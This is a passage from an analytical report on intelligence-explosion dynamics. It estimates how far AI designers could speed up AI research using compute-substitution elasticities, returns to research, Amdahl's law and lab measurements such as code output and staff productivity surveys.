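In the formula above, 30 copies at 30 times human speed supply 117 times the labour if λ is 0.4. A speed-up of 2 corresponds to σ of about 0.5, and a speed-up of 20 to σ of about 1.3. Greenblatt and Lifland's guess of 10 to 20 for AutomatedCorp corresponds to σ close to 1. These conversions probably make the interviewees look too pessimistic about research, because they were estimating all AI progress, and part of that comes from buying more chips, which would not arrive any sooner. If half of ordinary progress comes from chips, better methods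 would have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall pace.

The individual gains can't simply be multiplied together either. The third researcher expected at least a doubling from fixing bugs, another from better design, a factor of 10 from smaller experiments and 10 or more from sharing resources better. The product is at least 400, but the researcher estimated a factor of 20 for overall progress. Presumably the gains overlap, or something else soon limits progress.

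The interviews covered only five people, whom Forethought found through its own professional networks. Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They answered before anyone had used AI agents for much of this work. The reasons they gave are more useful than their numbers, and mostly concern whether an experiment that uses little computing power can replace one that uses a lot.

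### Two estimates of σ

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, one can infer σ from the change in compute per researcher.

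On this reading σ was 2.58, which means that a lab can easily replace compute with labour. But Whitfill and Wu suspected that the number of chips was the wrong thing to count, because experiments near the size of the largest models need more computing power as those models grow. So they tried a second version, in which research uses labour and near-frontier experiments, meaning those comparable to the largest training runs. In that version σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all, just as a left shoe can't replace a right one.

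The same facts can support both answers. Suppose computing power halves in price relative to wages, the largest training run becomes four times as big, and labs respond by using four times as much compute per researcher. If we measure compute in chips, the price halves and labs use four times as much per researcher, so σ is 2. If we measure it in frontier-sized experiments, the price doubles, because each experiment now needs four times as much compute at half the price per unit. Labs still run as many experiments per researcher as before, so σ is 0.

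If the weights are equal, the σ estimate of 2.58 implies that hiring would make the example lab's research 1.7 times as fast, and the AI designers would make it 10 times as fast. The estimate of 0 implies that neither would speed it up.

Both estimates are uncertain. For the second, Whitfill and Wu needed to know how much computing power each company used for research. Their only source was a press report that put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The 2024 ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year. That implies research used nine times as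 much computing power as training, rather than a third as much, although the two sources may define research differently.

The first estimate has a different weakness. If the number of chips were what mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. It also fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute another way. At 0.89, the AI designers' speed-up would be a little over 4. The second version stayed close to zero or below it in all their checks, but nearly all of those checks rely on the same assumption about research spending, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

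Both versions are also estimates from a period when people did the research and compute per researcher was rising. AI designers would sharply lower that ratio, and σ might then be different.

### More agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has since published figures on its own lab, where AI labour is growing very quickly. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, the output of coding agents for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December 2025 and the following summer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It also reports that the company's available computing power had grown significantly since 2025, so some of those experiments may be due more to new chips than to agents.

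It would be unfair to expect 124-fold progress from the 124-fold rise, because the typical researcher started from very little use and the length of what an agent writes is a poor measure of useful work. Measured in time, the growth is much smaller. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already do 46% of short research tasks on their own") reports that agents went from half a working day to 5.7 working days for each researcher each day. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of research to keep up with such measures, and it expects that compute may become a more important limit as others recede.

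Estimating σ from OpenAI would require a period when agents multiplied but the number of chips stayed the same. METR's report on Anthropic, quoted in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, comes a little closer because it found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* includes a survey of 101 research staff that gives a rough check on the equal weights. In separate questions, the median answers were that staff would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep their coding agents for three months. If those two losses would be equally harmful and λ is 0.7, labour and compute have almost exactly equal weights at σ = 1. If λ is 0.4, compute has a weight of about 0.36. These are opinions about short hypothetical losses, but they make equal weights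 look reasonable. They provide almost no information about σ, which matters mainly when the ratio of labour to compute changes a lot.

### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect a large speed-up usually accept that the supply of chips is fixed, but they think designers could get more useful experiments from those chips, for example by running smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu use x for the number of frontier-sized experiments that a lab can replace with smaller ones, using the compute for a single frontier-sized experiment. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from one a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But a designer who could learn as much from models half as large would double x, and the lab would get twice as many useful experiments from the same chips.

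Some methods only work at a large scale. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested it only on small models could wrongly discard it. Another example was the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The interviewee thought researchers could partly get round the problem by looking for the smallest scale at which testing each method is still informative. How much this helps is probably the most important unknown in this part of the estimate, and it also explains the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two results.

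Some research needs little compute. Interviewees mentioned better instructions for models, better software around them, and fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. One thought that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips does. Abundant AI designers could make a lot of progress there, but the improvements may run out sooner than those from better training of the whole model.

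A security restriction at OpenAI served as a rough, unplanned test of whether a lab can move its chips to other models. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure systems. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models made up about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments worth running, though we can't tell from these figures whether they learned as much from them.

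Fewer mistakes would also save compute. The interviewees' estimates of the gain from removing every bug ranged from 5% to a factor of 5, partly because they defined "bug" differently. A narrow definition covers only errors in the code, which waste little time in large experiments because researchers usually run a small version first. A broad definition also includes running an experiment for weeks before realising that it answered the wrong question. Avoiding that takes judgement, and the gain could be much larger.

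Stopping bad runs early similarly frees compute for more experiments. Suppose nine experiments in ten fail, and a designer can recognise each failure a quarter of the way through. The average experiment then uses about a third of its planned compute, so the lab can run about three times as many. If only half the experiments fail, it can run 1.6 times as many. Large training runs offer less room for such savings than small ones because teams already watch the large runs closely.

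Extra human staff could supply some of these savings too. If the example lab hired ten thousand people, they could check code and watch experiments through the night. They would find it harder to predict failures or judge how small an experiment can safely be, if even the best researchers already struggle with this. One interviewee thought competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as the noise in the results allows, and so doubted that even a perfect designer would gain much here. Another thought experiments differ enormously in value, so a designer who mostly picked the most valuable ones would gain a lot.

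### Data that nobody has yet

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the case that data, more than compute, would slow automated AI research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, argues that skills such as research judgement, coordinating dozens of projects or running a huge computing cluster depend on experience that exists only in people's heads. Some of the necessary data doesn't exist at all, because nobody has run the studies. Even a model that learned as efficiently as a person couldn't learn these things without the data.

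As a drastic remedy, Reed considers having every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wear a camera, explain their work aloud and answer the AI's questions. He expects that this would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add up to years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for AI developers, describes the same shortage on a smaller scale. His company needs experts in malicious instructions hidden in text a model reads to teach the model to resist them, and the supply of good experts is limited.

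Tom Davidson replies that people show how little data is necessary. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice. He expects automated researchers to find learning methods that close much of this gap. Until then, AI can make its own data wherever it can check the answers. It can write many mathematics problems, attempt them all and train on the solutions that pass the check. It can also generate data by playing games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, mastered chess by playing itself for four hours. AI companies also spend billions a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to find more.

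Davidson's reply seems fairly strong for the next few years of AI research, because much of the work is code that a program can test, and the experts whose knowledge the models lack already work at the lab. It is weaker for research judgement, where the right answer may take months to emerge and each lesson requires an experiment, so the shortage of data is partly a shortage of compute. The data shortage could be worse still outside software. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that robotics needs data from the physical world, which arrives very slowly however much thought is available, and suggested using that thought to get faster feedback.

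Hiring people can also supply new data. New employees bring knowledge that no model has learned, and they can write it down or turn it into practice tasks, whereas ten thousand copies of one AI designer all start with the same gaps in their knowledge.

### Steps that still need people

This report has so far assumed that AI designers can do every part of the research. Until they can, people will do the remaining steps at human pace, and by Amdahl's law those steps will come to take up most of the time. Suppose AI takes over some share of today's work, measured in time, and does each of those steps 10 or 100 times as fast.

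| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

When only half the work is automated, the AI's speed hardly matters. A lab at that stage could have superhuman AI programmers and still look much as it did before, because the programmers would spend their time waiting for people. Speed matters much more once almost all the work is automated. If AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work doubles the lab's pace.

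Current agents are in the upper part of the table. In OpenAI's November figures, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code to run and serve finished models. As agents take over monitoring, the other tasks fill more of the researchers' day. OpenAI calls the benefit "jagged", and an average across tasks would overstate how much faster a whole project goes.

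The law is less strict than it looks because people can switch tasks. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, all 1,000 researchers can turn to the last tenth, which then has ten times as many people on it. With λ at 0.4, they would finish it 2.5 times as fast, and the speed-up in the second row of the table would rise from 5.3 to 7.7. Hiring helps for the same reason. At this stage, people complement AI designers more than they compete with them, because new staff can do the steps that the AI can't.

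The share of work left to people is also likely to shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models each 1% improvement in technology as reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. Under Amdahl's law, halving that share doubles the maximum speedup, so the maximum rises from 10 times to 20 times when the human share falls from a tenth to a twentieth. A maximum calculated from what today's agents can't do therefore applies only to today's agents.

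Once AI does all the work, human-paced steps no longer limit the speed of research. If the AI does every task at least ten times as fast as a person, the labour as a whole goes at least ten times as fast. But the waits for chips and data remain, and they take up a larger share of each project than they did with human researchers. Human approvals would bring back a step that goes at human pace. If they take up 1% of a project's time today and can't go any faster, no designer could make the project go more than 100 times as fast. At 5%, the limit would be 20 times.

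## Whether the speed-up grows or fades

AI designers that make AI software twice as efficient also improve themselves, while human researchers who do so improve only the software. If the gain halves the computing power needed to run a model, the example lab can run 20,000 designers on the chips that used to run 10,000. A lab that relied on people would have to recruit another 10,000 researchers to keep up, and another 20,000 after the next doubling. If the gain instead reduces the computing power needed for training, the example lab can train a more capable designer with the computing power it already has.

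AI workforces could grow much larger than this. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level designers cost no more to run than current models, the company could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They expect such a workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years if efficiency keeps improving at its present rate. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

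### Harder ideas

A growing workforce also has to solve harder problems. One example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

Thorstad thinks findings like this put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion. Exponential growth seldom lasts, and growth that keeps accelerating is rarer still, yet he thinks believers mostly assume the growth they need to demonstrate. He also points out that exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in skills such as chess. But how much a steady gain matters depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are a poor guide to how useful a system is,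 and a steady rise in an AI designer's test scores would matter a great deal if each extra point doubled the research it could do.

The chip figures are less discouraging than they seem. Over about forty years, transistor density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of research effort produced nearly five doublings in density. If chips had designed their own successors, and denser chips had done proportionally more research, progress would have accelerated dramatically even though ideas were getting harder to find. It didn't accelerate because people still did the research, and denser chips didn't help them nearly enough to make an 18-fold increase in staff unnecessary.

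### The condition for acceleration

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. In general, it takes 2^(1/r) times as much. For chips, the equivalent of r is about 5.

A fixed human staff therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as long over each doubling as over the last, and slows down whatever r is. AI designers have more work to do each time too, but there are more of them to do it. If twice the software efficiency supplies twice the research labour, the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

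2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is below 1 only if r is above 1. The table is based on the assumptions that the first doubling takes one month in every case and that doubling the labour doubles the research.

| r | Time for each doubling relative to the last, fixed human staff | The same, AI designers | Months for five doublings, fixed human staff | The same, AI designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 83 | 9.9 |
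| 1 | 2 | 1 | 31 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 22 | 4.0 |

Forecasters argue mostly about whether r is above or below 1, because that determines whether progress speeds up or fades. The answer matters less for the comparison with hiring, because even at r = 0.7, where the AI designers' progress is slowing, they finish five doublings in ten months, while the fixed staff take almost seven years.

Actual labs add staff over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading labs grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025, which helps explain why human researchers have kept up a steady pace. But a lab can't keep tripling its staff for long, since one that started with 1,000 researchers would need 59 million after ten years.

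The calculation also assumes that research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, but it may grow by less. The pass-through, p, is the percentage by which research effort rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − p) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r × p is above 1. With a fixed human staff, p is zero. It was almost zero for chips too, so their progress did not accelerate despite an r of 5, because the workforce did not improve along with the product.

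### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson found for Forethought that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which means r is probably above 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think an explosion is less likely because ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Ideas can be getting harder to find even if r is above 1, since with r anywhere between 1 and 2 every doubling still takes more work than the last.

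Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1, the value below which the speed-up would fade.

The uncertainty is even greater than the intervals suggest, because nobody has good data on research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. That count may leave out people in neighbouring subfields who also drove progress. If their number grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be too high or too low.

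A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years. Some methods, including the Transformer, help mainly in large training runs, so estimates that attribute the whole gain to researchers overstate what r would be with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better methods help only until training compute becomes the limit. Progress would then stop without new chips, however clever the designers were.

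They reply that labs may have found methods that suit large training runs because the labs expected to have ever more chips. Labs therefore had little reason to look for methods that use a fixed supply better, which AI designers with no new chips would need. The estimates could then still hold, but this is a guess about research that nobody has tried at scale.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates consider only the first and longest phase of training, so they miss improvements from later training and from the tools around a model. They also measure how efficiently models are trained, but the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on how efficiently the models run, and research may affect the two differently.

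A simpler calculation shows that the evidence allows a wide range of values for r. If software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, r is 1. If inputs still triple but efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in their survey, r is 2.1. If efficiency grows by 50% a year, the estimate for small models, r is 0.4.

### The labour that better software supplies

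Chan and colleagues assume a pass-through of exactly 1 after full automation. This is close to simple arithmetic when running costs fall, because halving the cost of running a designer lets the lab run twice as many. It is much less certain for gains in capability, where a designer trained with twice the effective computing power has to be worth two of the old ones. They call this last assumption "potentially questionable".

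Davidson's figures for the value of ability provide a rough check on this assumption. His two estimates are that a tenfold increase in effective training compute would make research 2.2 or 4 times as fast. By his reckoning of what extra staff add, that is equivalent to having between 8 and 43 times as many researchers. A pass-through of 1 would make it equivalent to ten times as many. The assumption therefore fits the opinions of at least one forecaster, who also co-wrote the paper. No measurement supports it, because nobody has yet observed a fully automated lab.

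Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for the parallelization exponent, λ, and 1.01 for the rising difficulty of ideas, β, both averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. The ratio λ/β, called r, is about 1.39. With these values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the last. If software starts out doubling every 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' estimate of the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

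Naam disputes this λ in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, and a value above 1 is hard to believe for a workforce of millions. But a lower λ doesn't by itself reverse the forecast. The historical data mainly determine the ratio of λ to β, so a lower λ probably comes with a lower β and leaves r about the same.

What changes is the pace. The table keeps r at 1.39 and the pass-through at 1, and varies λ.

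| λ | Time for each doubling relative to the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Software gain needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 17 | 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.82 | 23 | 3,900-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 32 | 130,000-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 54 | nearly a billionfold |

If λ is 0.4, the speed-up happens gradually over four and a half years instead of dramatically in a year and a half. The slower speed-up also requires an enormous improvement in software, which may not be possible.

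Naam's objection is stronger if λ falls as the workforce grows, as it would if parallel work had a ceiling or returns were logarithmic. The historical estimates come from human research communities and can't show what would happen with millions of agents. If λ fell while β stayed the same, r would fall too, and an acceleration that began at r = 1.39 would eventually stop. Interconnects' essay *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that repetition and waste will grow as labs add agents and computing power, and that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

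### Feedback in today's labs

AI research isn't fully automated yet, so the pass-through in today's labs has to be estimated separately. Cunningham and colleagues try to do this by tracing the effect of an improvement through each stage of research.

Each effect is measured by an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. If algorithms that are 1% more efficient make a model 2% more capable on some scale, and each 1% of capability raises research effort by 0.3%, then effort rises by 2 × 0.3% = 0.6%, so the pass-through is 0.6. Because the elasticities multiply, one very weak effect is enough to make the whole loop weak. If better algorithms feed back into research by several routes, the contributions of those routes are added together.

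The strength of the main loop is the pass-through multiplied by r. If this product is above 1, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating on its own.

To quantify this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Gaining one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They take r to be 1, so research effort must grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress from slowing. Each extra point must therefore make the lab's research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

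The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with Anthropic's coding agent, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, Anthropic's research would have had to become about ten times as productive over the same period.

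Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, since people tend to overrate the help they get. The figure also measures researcher uplift, which is larger than the gain in total research effort because experiments need chips as well as people. If labour and chips contribute equally, quadrupling only the labour doubles the effort.

They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. The average gain of 9% a point covers a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to doing much of the work, so the gain from the latest point may be well above the average. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would normally make such a shift only if it expected the agents to be worth more than the experiments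 they displaced, though we can't tell from the growth rate how large the share is now.

### Why three calculations disagree

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. He illustrates this with a chart that links to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures give a strength of 0.56. Chan and colleagues' figures for a fully automated lab give 1.39.

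The table gives the strength of the loop for several values of r and of the pass-through. The first three rows show the strength if the 16 points of ECI gained since early 2025 have multiplied research effort by 1.4, 2 or 4. The last row shows it if AI does all the research and labour grows in proportion to software.

| Growth in research effort | Pass-through | Strength if r = 1 | Strength if r = 1.39 | Strength if r = 2.1 |
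|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times over 16 points | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 2 times over 16 points | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 4 times over 16 points | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.18 |
| In proportion to software | 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 2.1 |

The three forecasts differ more because of the pass-through than because of r. Using the r of 1.39 would raise Cunningham and colleagues' estimate only to 0.78, still below 1, the level at which progress neither speeds up nor slows down. Chan and colleagues' estimate would fall to 1 if r were 1.

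The model gives Naam's range, without an especially pessimistic value of r, if AI has multiplied research effort by roughly 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025, which is plausible. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and they have the same reasons as Anthropic's staff to overestimate. So 5 to 10 times is a reasonable estimate of the current gap, though probably near the pessimistic end for the labs that use AI most.

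In the table's most optimistic case, where efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort has truly risen fourfold, the loop is already above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' negative finding therefore depends partly on their choice of an efficiency estimate from 2024. The finding still holds at the higher estimate if research effort has only doubled, which seems more likely for the reasons they give.

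All of this is consistent with the forecast for a fully automated lab, because the pass-through should rise as AI takes over more of the work. Once AI does all of it, every improvement in the software improves the entire workforce. Naam's 5 to 10 reflects how far labs are from full automation as much as what would happen once they reached it. His stronger claim, that even full autonomy wouldn't bring a runaway, depends on diminishing returns, and therefore on the values of r and λ when the workforce is very large.

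Limited computing power could also keep the strength of the loop below 1 after full automation. Chan and colleagues leave computing power out of their calculation for simplicity. Suppose σ, the ease of replacing chips with labour, is 1, and labour and chips contribute equally. Doubling labour alone then has the same effect as increasing both labour and chips by 41%, so the pass-through falls to 0.5. If the historical r of 1.39 reflects people and chips growing together, the strength of the loop becomes 0.69, and the speed-up fades. For it to grow, designers would also have to get steadily more out of each experiment.

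### Short bursts and other loops

A loop above 1 may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce what they call a growth spurt. If AI designers can improve only the processes that account for half the cost of training a model, then by Amdahl's law they can at most double the efficiency of training. Progress on those processes could therefore keep accelerating while the finished models hardly improved.

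They similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI designers could get rapidly better at cutting the cost of training, where a program can check the results, without getting much better at tasks where good answers are hard to recognise. That would still count as a large research speed-up by the definition used here, since better methods would be arriving faster, but a company that wanted AI to run its sales department might notice very little improvement.

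Narrowly trained designers may not be enough for long, however. If the easy, checkable improvements run out and the next ones require a new idea about how models learn, the designers will need judgement that their training didn't supply. Optimising for a better score might also produce a method that makes models learn much faster from new experience, which would turn a narrow speed-up into a broad one.

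Better methods make agents cheaper to run, so a lab can afford more of them, and these may find further improvements. This particular feedback loop looks weak at present. In a METR experiment, agents worked on speeding up the training of NanoGPT. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed, and their gains fell off much more slowly as spending rose. The agents' results came from a single run, so the exact point where they levelled off is unreliable. But if agents generally exhaust the easy improvements this quickly, halving their cost will not produce much more research.

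Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for the chips, data and staff to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to work more slowly than the one through software, though it could relieve the shortages that hold research back. It also differs less between AI designers and hired staff, because a lab whose human researchers built a better product would also earn more and buy more chips, and the difference would be in how soon that product arrived.

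### The time and room left to accelerate

Each cycle of the loop takes time, which the calculations above ignore. A lab must train the better designer before using it, and the largest training runs can last three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI capability can't go to infinity in finite time unless the time per cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero.

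That still leaves room for growth much faster than exponential. Suppose every generation takes three months, and the first makes software twice as efficient, the next three times, the next four times, and so on. After two years and eight generations, software would be 362,880 times as efficient, though the growth would never become infinite. Labs can also shorten the wait between improvements by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, as Chan and colleagues note, or by using more efficient methods to train a comparable model sooner. How much time either approach could save is unknown.

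Software efficiency must also have a limit, because any task takes some minimum amount of computation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden include this limit in their model, so returns to research fall as software approaches it. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that in March 2025 Davidson estimated that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly ten.

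These forecasts require software to be far below the limit of its possible efficiency. If methods become 3 times as efficient and computing power grows 4-fold in a normal year, three years of progress amount to a gain of about 1,700-fold. Without new chips, all of that gain has to come from software. Ten years of progress would require a gain of about 60 billionfold. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much, and past progress can't settle the question, because software far below its limit would improve in much the same way wherever the limit was.

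A low ceiling on software improvement would limit the acceleration but not remove the AI designers' advantage over hired staff. Suppose software can improve only a thousandfold, r stays at 1.39 until then, labour grows in proportion to software, and chips are not a constraint. If λ is 1.4, the AI designers would be making progress 15 times as fast at the end as at the start. If λ is 0.4, they would be only about twice as fast, but a fixed human staff that started at the same pace would have slowed to about a seventh of it once software had improved that much. The designers would then be improving software 16 times as fast as the human staff.

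## Checking estimates against measurements inside AI companies

AI companies publish figures on how much their own systems help with research, and the figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Counts of code show how much programmers produce, whether or not it is useful. Surveys record how productive people feel. A controlled trial times similar tasks with and without AI, so nobody has to guess how long the work would otherwise have taken. The rate at which a company's models improve is the closest measure of the research speed-up, since it reflects everything that goes into the models, but it doesn't show the cause.

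### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic reports that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

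In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what eight times the code would imply for researcher uplift. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His simplest model assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. Then

uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that used to go on coding.

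This formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of a researcher's other work, such as thinking and writing. Kwa varied that assumption using an elasticity of substitution, which resembles σ but applies to two parts of one person's job rather than to labour and chips.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Gain per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
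|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because an eightfold rise in code can come about in different ways. If code is a poor replacement, researchers cut back on coding once they have enough and spend the time saved on the rest of the job. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding 23 times as productive. If code is a good replacement, they code for most of the day, and a much smaller gain per hour is enough. The estimate is this stable only when the increase in code is close to 7.4-fold (the square of the constant e), so the same method would give a less certain answer for a company whose code output had risen 50-fold.

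The bigger doubt is whether a line of code still represents as much useful work as it used to. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code in which mistakes have serious consequences, and allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer programs for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2.

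Some of the code may have little value. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people now redo a project's entire statistical analysis just to check one result. Other people may code too much because they find it fun with AI. On the other hand, if AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's figure rises to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the guess that coding used to take half of researchers' time.

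An uplift of 2.5 doesn't make the whole lab 2.5 times as fast, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

research speed-up = uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same chips, an uplift of 2.5 gives a speed-up of 1.7, and an uplift of 2.83 gives 1.8. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. This can explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, although its engineers produced almost six times as much code in the first quarter.

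### How productive people feel

Anthropic's staff have reported growing gains from AI. In August 2025, engineers there could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly the tedious ones, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). A LessWrong post by wunan records that by November, the heaviest users put their uplift at a median of 2 and a mean of more than 3. The median was 4 in March 2026. By that autumn, people using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this estimate, which came from interviews and informal Slack polls, was double what staff had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

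People can give such answers honestly and still misjudge the value of their work. Suppose an engineer used to finish one task a day and now finishes 12, but each of the 11 extra tasks is worth a tenth as much as the first. The engineer finishes 12 times as many tasks, but their total value has only a little more than doubled. Tom Cunningham calls extra tasks like these, which nobody would have bothered with before, "Cadillac tasks".

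Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a survey of its staff as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) found in May that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were coarsely graded and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this mainly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

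The rise in poll estimates from 2 to 12 in about a year is harder to dismiss than the 12 itself. If respondents always exaggerated by the same factor, the sixfold increase would still be accurate. But the polls asked different groups in different ways, and the exaggeration may grow as AI makes it easier to do unimportant work.

### Trials with and without AI

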